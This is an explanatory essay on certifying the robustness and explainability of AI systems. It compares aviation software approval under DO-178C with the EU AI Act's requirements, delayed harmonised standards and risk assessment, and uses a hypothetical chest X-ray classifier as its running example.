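# Certifying the robustness and explainability of AI before its correct behaviour can be guaranteed

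## What certification means and why learned systems are hard to certify

Certification is a formal statement by a responsible body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. In January 2020, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, considered how to certify artificial intelligence. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they wrote that tools were "not yet available to properly guarantee the right behaviour" of AI-based systems, but proposed certifying these systems on other evidence.

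Their scheme combined a careful risk assessment with extensive testing. The risk assessment would cover the system's effects on its surroundings, its known vulnerabilities and the people who might exploit them. The testing would examine the system's transparency, explainability and performance in edge cases. Applicants would also have to show good performance on several datasets, including outside ones not used in training. They advised that humans should supervise and take the final decision in critical settings where no safe and secure technical solution exists. They also raised the possibility of giving certificates an expiry date. This was technical advice, not Commission policy, though the EU has since passed the AI Act in 2024.

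The proposal's testing pillar relies on explainability, but Hamon and colleagues also reported that AI systems of the day generally did not show the reasons for their outputs, and that most methods for extracting those reasons were statistical tools with errors of their own. So in 2020, part of the evidence meant to substitute for a guarantee was itself in doubt.

### The terms, applied to one example

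The example throughout is an imaginary classifier that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its figures are illustrative unless they come from a named study. The classifier takes a frontal chest film of an adult and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the film moves to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The classifier is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data (here, millions of numbers adjusted on labelled films) rather than from rules written by a programmer.

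Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 such films a year and 200 of them show a collapsed lung. At one threshold the classifier flags 180 of the 200, along with 490 of the 9,800 other films, so about 27% of its flags are right. At a lower threshold it might flag 190 of the 200 but raise 980 false alarms. Nobody can work out which threshold is better from mathematics alone. Hamon and colleagues used a tumour detector to make the same point, that somebody has to decide what score is good enough for a particular use.

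A guarantee would be a proof that the classifier meets a stated specification on every input in a stated domain. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is simply that the same items come out in ascending order. Nobody can specify in pixels what a collapsed lung looks like, which is why the developer turned to learning. Malware detection has the same problem because, as Hamon and colleagues noted, no formal specification of a malicious file exists. Mathematicians can still prove narrower things, such as that no tiny change to one particular X-ray would alter the classifier's answer, but this doesn't prove that the answer is right.

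Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs are unusual, corrupted, shifted or chosen by an attacker. For the classifier, such inputs could include an underexposed film, an image from a new make of X-ray machine, or one that a fraudster has doctored to support an insurance claim.

An edge case is a rare or extreme input or situation within the intended use. Average test scores reveal little about how a system handles edge cases. Suppose ten of the 200 collapsed lungs appear on films of patients lying flat, where the escaped air gathers in a different place. The classifier could miss eight of those ten and still score 180 out of 200. A real example is the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Hamon and colleagues, who drew on the accident investigation, the software alternately classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and an unknown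 static object, then as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact. Its designers had not provided for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in a form that a particular audience can use. A radiologist may want to see which part of the lung raised the model's score for an X-ray, while an engineer may want to know whether the model is responding to the lung at all. Transparency means that the developer discloses how it built, trained and tested the system, and the system's intended use. Hamon and colleagues used "transparency" more broadly and counted interpretability as its highest level. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a company could publish every parameter and training X-ray without giving the radiologist any idea why a particular X-ray scored 0.8.

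A certificate can cover a product, the process used to develop it, or the organisation responsible for it. A product certificate for the classifier would cover how one version performs on a stated kind of film. A process certificate would cover how the developer worked, for example whether two radiologists labelled each training film and whether the test films were kept separate. An organisational certificate would cover who is responsible for safety, how staff handle complaints and what records they keep. The distinction matters because a well-run company with a careful procedure can still ship a poor classifier. In practice, however, a certification body may approve a product largely on evidence about the process behind it, as happens in aviation.

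### How aircraft software gets its approval

Developers of airborne software follow a guidance document called DO-178C, which a joint American and European committee completed in 2011. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78* that it is an update of DO-178B, from 1992, not a rewrite, so studies of the older version mostly still apply.

To certify an aircraft, engineers first list what could go wrong with it and how bad each failure would be, before anyone looks at software. For a catastrophic failure, the accepted maximum rate is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which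 makes 100 conditions per aircraft. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of no more than about 1 in 10⁷ × 100 hours, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The severity of the failure then sets the software level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Rushby counts 66 DO-178B objectives at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D.

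Most of these objectives concern a chain of documents. The developer turns the system requirements into high-level software requirements, refines those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and writes the code. Traces link these in both directions, so a reviewer can find the requirement behind any line of code, or the code and tests for any requirement.

Testing follows the same chain. For example, a requirement might be that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. The developer writes tests from the requirement, runs them, and measures which parts of the code they exercised. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (silence), and low with the gear down (silence). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified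 Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes this criterion in detail. The criterion is useful mostly for the gaps it exposes, since code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for.

The authority certifies a complete aircraft or engine, not the software by itself, because, as Rushby explains, many hazards come from unforeseen interactions between systems that looked separate. The X-ray classifier has a similar problem, since the harm from a missed collapsed lung depends on how the hospital works. The miss causes a delay if a radiologist reads every film anyway, but the harm is far worse if nobody looks at the unflagged films until the next day.

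### Where the method fails for a learned model

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares the objectives of DO-178C with how developers build a neural network. It assumes the easier case, a network that stops learning before it enters service.

The first problem is traceability. A neural network's code is short, and reviewers can learn almost nothing from it about what the network does, because the behaviour is encoded in the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A reviewer can trace the line that multiplies two arrays to a requirement to multiply two arrays, but no one can name the requirement that weight number 2,114,806 of the X-ray classifier serves. Because people cannot read the weights, they also cannot review them for accuracy or consistency, or show that the tests cover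 whatever the weights encode.

Code coverage also fails, because a developer can achieve it without learning whether the network works. A typical network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, with hardly any branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code. A single chest X-ray would therefore satisfy the measure, even if the network had random weights and could not interpret the image.

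DO-178C allows developers to treat tables and databases as configuration files, but they must then verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents. This is feasible for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network if its weights are treated as a configuration file.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that much of a learned system's intended behaviour emerges from the training data and never appears in a written requirement. The developer of the classifier can write "flag collapsed lungs", but the classifier learns what counts as a collapsed lung from the judgements of the people who labelled the films.

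Planning, version control, quality assurance and tests against high-level requirements work for a network much as they do for other software. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet every objective at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. This is possible because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, which is where they place the network, so developers don't have to trace its weights, which nobody can do. That is a legitimate way to approve an advisory function, but it doesn't help with a system whose errors can kill. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Holzapfel, 2023) presents a network for reading airport signs as certifiable at Level C, one level stricter. Regulators have started work on separate rules for machine learning.

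### The older practice was never a proof

Ordinary software, like learned systems, comes without a guarantee of correct behaviour. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years, so developers test a sample. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that any conclusion about software quality drawn without testing every possible input "is fraught with danger", and they give this as one reason for relying on coverage measures.

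Even perfect compliance would show only that the code matches its requirements. Holloway and Graydon observe that following the guidance may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports that in most recorded incidents the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. One example is an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 manoeuvred without commands from its crew. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, the software had accepted data from a failed accelerometer, and its testers had not considered all possible input conditions. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

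Aviation states its safety targets as failure rates, but the objectives of DO-178B concern correctness, and a developer aiming at a lower rate has to meet more of them. This doesn't explain why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. Rushby proposes an explanation. Let p be the probability that the software has any dangerous flaw, and q the probability that flawed software fails on a given occasion. The probability of failure is then at most p × q. Nuclear regulators assume that a flaw exists (p = 1) and test until q is below about one in a thousand. Aviation assumes that a flawed program will fail (q = 1), so p alone must meet the target. A target of 10⁻⁹ would require reviews and tests that leave no more than one program in a billion flawed.

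Rushby does not believe they achieve this. He estimates from known incidents that recent aircraft software may fail at around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If the heavy testing of whole aircraft has pushed q below 10⁻³, then Level A may give a p of only about 10⁻⁴. The calculation is rough, but few people can improve on it because companies do not publish their internal data. Daniels found no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A, or of any difference in defects between the levels, and called even Level A software "far from defect-free".

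However, when Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no investigation had blamed software for the loss of one carrying passengers. Rushby credits this record to the guidance, but also to experienced companies, a habit of investigating every incident, and designs that change slowly. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later, in 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

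Demanding a guarantee from learned systems therefore holds them to a standard that approved aircraft software has never met. But unlike that software, they lack a trace linking requirements to code and tests. After the 777 incident, investigators could identify the error, and programmers could correct the faulty logic, link the change to a requirement and rerun the relevant tests. When the X-ray classifier misses a collapsed lung, no line of code is at fault. The developer can add the film to the training data and retrain, but that changes weights throughout the network. It may also change the classifier's answers on films it used to read correctly, and no trace shows which ones to check.

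## What European law requires and which standards exist

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that sells it under its own name, to show before the sale that the system meets a list of requirements. The list does not include a guarantee of correct behaviour. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. Some providers may carry it out themselves, while others need a notified body, an outside organisation that a European state has authorised to do this work.

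A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or a safety component of such a product, if those laws require an outside assessment. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The X-ray classifier is high-risk in the first way, because EU medical device law normally requires a notified body to assess software that informs a diagnosis.

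### The requirements, article by article

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand to suit the system's intended purpose.

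Before testing, the classifier's provider might require it to flag at least 88% of collapsed lungs and raise false alarms on no more than 6% of other films. At its first decision threshold, the classifier passes with 90% and 5%. A competitor might require only 75% of collapsed lungs to be flagged and pass with a worse product. Article 9 requires both companies to have a performance threshold, but the Act does not specify a figure, so an assessor who thinks 75% is too low has to argue on medical grounds.

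Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (here, the hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In practice much of this comes down to the instructions for use. They must give the intended purpose, the accuracy and robustness that the provider found in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. If the provider knows that the classifier misses eight of every ten collapsed lungs in patients lying flat, the hospital should find that in the instructions. The duty to explain single outputs is weaker, since the instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". (A separate right to an explanation, in Article 86, binds the deployer.)

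Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting its output automatically, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A radiologist can easily overrule a false alarm from the classifier, but when the classifier misses a collapsed lung, there is no alarm to prompt a review.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. It sets no failure rate, such as aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no level of confidence. A single figure could hardly suit both software that ranks job applicants and software that controls a medical device, which the article also covers, but the Act does not set separate figures for different uses either.

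### How much robustness is "appropriate"

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives a detailed legal reading of Article 15. It points out that the Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do. In the Act, the term covers accidental causes of failure, such as errors, faults and inconsistencies, so it applies to an underexposed X-ray. Deliberate attacks, such as a fraudster doctoring the film, come under cybersecurity.

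The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity affects how much the provider has to do. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of both, but systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults and only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its meaning for robustness, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. They suggest that the standard for attacks is lower because providers have little control over attackers.

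Articles 8 and 9 soften the requirement that a system be "as resilient as possible". Article 8 makes the required level depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows the provider to balance one requirement against another and to leave an acceptable residual risk. On this reading, a provider who ignored a well-known method for making classifiers cope with new X-ray machines would have to justify the omission, but one who used every known method would comply even if the classifier still failed often, provided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Compliance would therefore still depend on what counts as acceptable. No court has tested this reading, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

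Whether a system looks robust can depend on the choice of metric. At its first threshold, the classifier gets 9,490 of 10,000 films right, an overall accuracy of 94.9%. Suppose the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and the classifier now flags 150 of the 200 collapsed lungs instead of 180, with no change in false alarms. Overall accuracy falls only to 94.6%, but the share of collapsed lungs flagged falls from 90% to 75%. A program that never flagged anything would have an overall accuracy of 98%. Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider. Nolte and colleagues note that a model may appear more robust under some metrics than under others, and they call for research on "robustness hacking".

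The Act also does not define "consistent" performance. Machine-learning researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time, but by that measure a classifier that misses half of all collapsed lungs every month is consistent.

The Act regulates systems, but most research on robustness concerns models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that an assessor has to examine each component and then combine the results. For the classifier, that means examining both the neural network and the software that fetches and converts the films. If the network detects 90% of collapsed lungs and the conversion software loses one film in ten at random, the system detects 81%, which tests of the network alone would not reveal.

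Nolte and colleagues propose no thresholds of their own. They want technical standards and guidelines from the Commission to define the required level.

### Who does the assessing

Article 43 lets providers assess themselves in seven of the eight Annex III areas. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU law. No outsider has to see the test results before the sale, although national authorities can demand them afterwards.

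Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have applied in full the relevant harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has written to replace them. Otherwise they must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. A lack of standards does not change who assesses a hiring tool.

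For products that other EU laws regulate, the provider follows the procedure in those laws, which then also covers the AI requirements. The notified body that examines the X-ray classifier as a medical device would also check it against Articles 9 to 15. The body can ask for the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. The certificate it issues is valid for at most five years, so the law now requires the expiry date that Hamon and colleagues raised as a possibility in 2020.

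The case for self-assessment is partly practical, because outside assessors need staff who understand these systems and EU states have been slow to designate them. The provider also knows its system best and risks a fine if its declaration is false. But self-assessment suits requirements that anyone can check afterwards, such as the maximum voltage of a plug. The provider of a hiring tool chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and the Act contains no figure that an authority could cite if it later disagreed.

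### What a harmonised standard would add

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing figures. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, and a European standards organisation drafts it. The Commission then reviews the draft and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity.

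Standards remain voluntary. A provider can show by other means that its level of robustness is appropriate, but it then has to make the whole argument itself. If it follows a standard, it only has to show that it did what the standard prescribes. This presumption of conformity is therefore very useful to providers, but its soundness depends on the tests and thresholds in the standard.

The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that the Commission and the standards organisations agreed on. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and allow an objective check of compliance. A standard that only told providers to test robustness "appropriately" ought to fail. When Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the problems they found included the level of detail in the technical requirements.

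### One standard out of the set

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, they missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the work, describes emergency measures that their technical board adopted in October 2025. Small groups of experts already active on the committee would finish the drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, the organisations could publish it without the usual final vote.

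The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, followed in October 2026 and covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that all the others were still in development then. The table combines its account with a July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal, and the German register entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. "pr" marks a draft.

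| Requirement | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Article 12, logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Article 13, transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Article 14, human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Article 15, accuracy | Presumably part 4 of EN 18229 | In development |
| Article 15, robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
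| Article 15, cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Article 17, quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised, October 2026 |
| Article 43, conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Robustness is the requirement that most needs a technical standard, but work on its part began last, sixteen months after the original deadline for the whole set. That start date in DIN's register probably marks when robustness became a separate project, since the Commission had drafts of all the standards to review in early 2025. But the committee still has to complete a text, hold a public enquiry and deal with the comments before the Commission can review it.

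EN 18286 cannot fill the gap because it covers how a company organises its work, not how its product performs. Even if the maker of the X-ray classifier followed the standard fully, it would gain no presumption that the classifier is accurate, robust or transparent.

Providers also cannot simply rely on existing international standards. Many companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission decided that this standard could not cover the Act's quality management requirement, because it has a different objective and a different idea of risk. Portail Qualité lists published international standards on the robustness of neural networks and on explainability. An assessor can treat these as evidence of the state of the art, but following them does not create a presumption of conformity.

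### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to make the start date depend on the availability of standards instead. Annex III duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and duties for regulated products twelve months after. Even if none became available, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

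The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, turns those two backstops into fixed dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote on 16 June 2026 of 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May, which conflicts with Parliament's record. The stated purpose of the delay is to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place.

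Niestadt reports sharply divided views on the proposal. Associations of small businesses argued that their members could not comply without standards and guidance, and two telecoms associations wanted a full year between the standards being ready and the duties applying. Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save companies between €68 million and €204 million a year in administrative costs, but it did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

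The small businesses' concern was reasonable, because it is hard to plan for a duty to reach an undefined level. But the delay means that a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without any conformity assessment under the Act until December 2027. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the robustness standard is late again. In that case, providers will have to argue for their own thresholds, and assessors will have to judge them case by case.

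The amendment also reduces the number of systems the rules cover. According to the European Parliament, AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance no longer automatically count as safety components if their failure would not endanger health or safety. AI in machinery now has to meet only the machinery safety law. The X-ray classifier should still be covered from August 2028, but that could change. Niestadt cites a warning from the Standing Committee of European Doctors that revisions to other laws, including the one on medical devices, might stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying to high-risk systems.

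### Who decides what is acceptable

Suppose the robustness standard allowed a classifier's detection rate to fall by up to three percentage points when a hospital changes its X-ray machine. In a hospital that sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, that would permit up to six more missed cases. Engineers can estimate this number, but their training does not qualify them to decide whether it is acceptable. Galvagna (2023) raised this objection before the Act became law, in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute. She argued that standards organisations seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide how to interpret fundamental rights.

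The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory raised the same concern by counting who sat on the committee, JTC 21. It found that 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in the working groups. The two results may not conflict, because one covers the committee and the other its working groups, and some "independents" may be people whom the campaigners counted as consultants. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the list of members there omits their employers.

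The Commission defends industry's strong presence on the committee on the grounds that turning legal requirements into tests takes technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the results. If the committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, it would lose every expert who works for an AI provider. This is a fair reason to have engineers write the test methods, but a weaker one for letting them set the pass mark, because their employers will have to meet it.

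The Commission has limited control over the standards. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for their content and could only decide whether to endorse them. Replying later to the Ombudsman, it accepted responsibility for monitoring the process closely and said seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. But it maintained that it may not interfere with technical content if a standard matches the law and the committee followed proper procedure. "Six more missed cases" could easily pass as technical content. Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after publication. The Commission can also write its own specifications if a standard proves inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

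Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes, its working documents and the affiliations of its experts. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission answered that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, notes that the Court had not decided that point.

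Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations to open up their procedures. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request on 27 November.

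CEN and CENELEC had already given their position in a statement that the European Commission enclosed with its February reply. Under their rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved. They pointed out that all interested parties can comment on a finished draft in the public enquiry, and that for AI they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. An enquiry would let a patients' group see a three-point allowance and object to it, but the group would not learn who had proposed the figure or which stricter ones the committee had rejected. Since the emergency measures of October 2025, a draft that does well in the enquiry can go straight to publication.

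## Assessing the risk and stating the claim

The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the scope published in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The company that sells the X-ray classifier therefore has to decide how many missed collapsed lungs are tolerable and defend that number to an assessor.

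The draft is the closest Europe has to a common procedure for the risk assessment that Hamon and colleagues proposed. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records that the public enquiry opened in May 2026 and that the German standards body invited comments until 11 November. Publication is planned for March 2027. The draft sets out an order of work but gives no presumption of conformity.

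### From hazard to remaining risk

The draft treats risk as having two components, the probability of a harm and its severity. The provider sets its acceptability criteria and describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It then identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each and compares the estimates with the criteria. After testing the system and adding controls, it evaluates the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall. Once the system is on sale, the provider collects information from its use and revises the assessment.

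Suppose the classifier's instructions say that it only reorders the reading list and that a radiologist must read every film. In one hospital, the night staff get used to reading the flagged films and leaving the rest until morning. The draft's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers this habit if it results from predictable human behaviour, even if nobody intends it. The provider therefore has to consider what happens when the classifier misses a collapsed lung at night. The film waits until morning, the patient goes untreated, and in the worst case the trapped air presses on the heart and kills the patient.

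The classifier misses 20 collapsed lungs a year in this hospital. If a quarter of those patients arrive at night, and one in 50 of the night-time patients comes to serious harm before morning, the hospital can expect one case of serious harm every ten years. Across 300 such hospitals, that is 30 cases a year. The provider can estimate the number of misses from tests and the share of night-time cases from hospital records, but the one-in-50 rate of harm is close to a guess. If the true rate were one in ten, there would be 150 cases a year across the 300 hospitals.

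The next step is to choose controls in the order set by the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*. The provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add safeguards, where appropriate, against risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give the hospital information and, where appropriate, training. For the classifier, the provider could change the design by retraining it on more films of patients lying flat, the group for which it does worst. A safeguard would be to move any film that nobody has read within an hour to the top of the list. The information would include a warning that an unflagged film may still show a collapsed lung. The warning is the cheapest of these measures, but it only works if tired staff remember it.

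Some controls create new risks. Lowering the classifier's threshold would halve the number of missed collapsed lungs but double the false alarms. The extra false alarms would push other patients' films down the list, including some with urgent conditions that the classifier cannot detect.

If the provider chooses the one-hour rule and it works 19 times out of 20, the estimate for 300 hospitals falls from 30 cases a year to 1.5. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who decides. Under the draft standard, the provider decides. A notified body can challenge the provider's decision about the classifier, but most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves.

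Companies can differ widely in the risk they accept. MEDTEQ's *ISO 14971*, an essay on auditing risk management files, reports that some companies require a severe event to be rarer than one in a million per year, while others accept one in 100,000 uses. It estimates that these limits differ by a factor of roughly 1,000. For the X-ray classifier, the difference would be even larger. Without the one-hour rule, the classifier would seriously harm one patient per 100,000 films, which just meets the looser limit. But a hospital takes 10,000 films a year, so its yearly risk would be 100,000 times the stricter limit. Both limits are objective in that anyone can compare an estimate with them. The draft includes a process for setting such criteria and an annex on the evidence for them, which may narrow the range.

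### How severity sets the evidence

Guidance on medical software often gives severity more weight than probability. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* says that the probability of software faults is very difficult to estimate, so assessors most often need to judge these risks by the severity of the harm alone. ISO's (2020) guidance for medical devices in general has a separate clause on risks whose probability cannot be estimated.

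According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the 2006 version of IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, went further and told manufacturers to assume that a software failure was certain. This usefully directs attention to what happens after a failure, such as whether a radiologist would catch it. But it leaves out how often the software fails, so a classifier that misses 1% of collapsed lungs looks no safer than one that misses 10%. The 2015 version dropped the rule, which the institute calls "highly problematic".

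In one respect, a classifier is easier to assess than ordinary software, because it makes mistakes often enough to count. A provider that has seen 20 misses in 200 cases does not need to assume that failure is certain or leave probability out of the assessment. But those misses are evidence only about conditions like those in the test, so they do not give the classifier's failure rate on images from an X-ray machine that comes on the market next year.

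Severity also determines how much evidence an assessor should demand. In aviation, software levels set this requirement. For AI, *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) describes a Swiss certification scheme that sorts systems into minimal, limited and high risk and adjusts the rigour of the evaluation accordingly.

The same classifier could need very different evidence in two hospitals. In one, a radiologist reads every film within an hour, so a miss causes a short delay, and a test on several hundred stored films might be enough. The other hospital wants to send patients home without anyone reading their films if the classifier doesn't flag them, so a patient could die from a miss. An assessor there should demand a much lower miss rate, greater confidence in the result, and probably a trial in working hospitals. A certificate that names only the network therefore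 leaves out the most important fact, which is how the hospital will use it.

### A claim that can fail

"The classifier reliably detects collapsed lungs" is not a testable claim, because nobody has said which films it covers or how many misses would refute it. A testable claim needs four parts: a domain of use (the written conditions under which it holds), a property, a tolerated failure rate and a level of confidence. For the classifier, it might read:

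> The provider claims with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 120 of every 1,000 chest films on which at least two of three radiologists see a collapsed lung. The claim covers frontal digital films of adults who were standing or lying flat, taken on machines from three named makers.

The provider also needs a claim about false alarms, for example at most 60 per 1,000 other films. Otherwise, a program that flagged every film would pass.

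Anyone who reports the failure rate has to say what it is a fraction of. Twenty misses a year is 100 per 1,000 collapsed lungs, but 2 per 1,000 films. An advertiser could truthfully quote the second figure to make the system sound fifty times better.

A 95% confidence level means that a classifier whose true miss rate is above the limit should pass the test by luck no more than 5% of the time. The example classifier missed 20 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 100 per 1,000. Although this rate is within the claimed limit, it does not support the claim at 95% confidence, because a classifier with a true rate of 120 per 1,000 would do at least as well in more than one test in five. The provider needs to test more films or make a weaker claim.

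The domain of use is the hardest part to write because it has to name the conditions that affect performance, which may include the data source and equipment. Innolitics, which summarises filings to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports figures for one product tested on 300 chest films. The product detected 85.3% of collapsed lungs in a dataset from outside the United States. Across groups of films sorted by scanner resolution, the detection rate ranged from 89.5% to 93.1%, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so chance could explain the difference.

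Patient groups matter even more in the classifier example, where the classifier misses eight of the ten collapsed lungs in patients lying flat but only 12 of the other 190. A provider could exclude patients lying flat from the domain, which would lower the miss rate from 100 to 63 per 1,000 collapsed lungs without improving the classifier. This would be legitimate if the hospital could reliably keep their X-rays away from the classifier. But people who cannot stand for an X-ray are often the sickest, and the certificate would no longer cover them.

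Even if the domain includes both groups, the overall miss rate depends on the mix. In the original hospital, 5% of patients with a collapsed lung are lying flat. In a trauma centre where 40% are, the same classifier would miss about 358 per 1,000, more than three times the advertised rate, even if the centre used it entirely within its written domain. The provider should therefore make a separate claim for each group on which the classifier might perform very differently, or state the mix that its overall figure assumes.

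### What real products claim

The FDA (2026) cleared a real product of this kind, CXRDetectAI, in July. The company's summary defines its domain of use as frontal chest films of adults, and its purpose as putting urgent cases first in a list that trained specialists read. It also states that nobody should use the results alone for clinical decisions or to rule out a collapsed lung.

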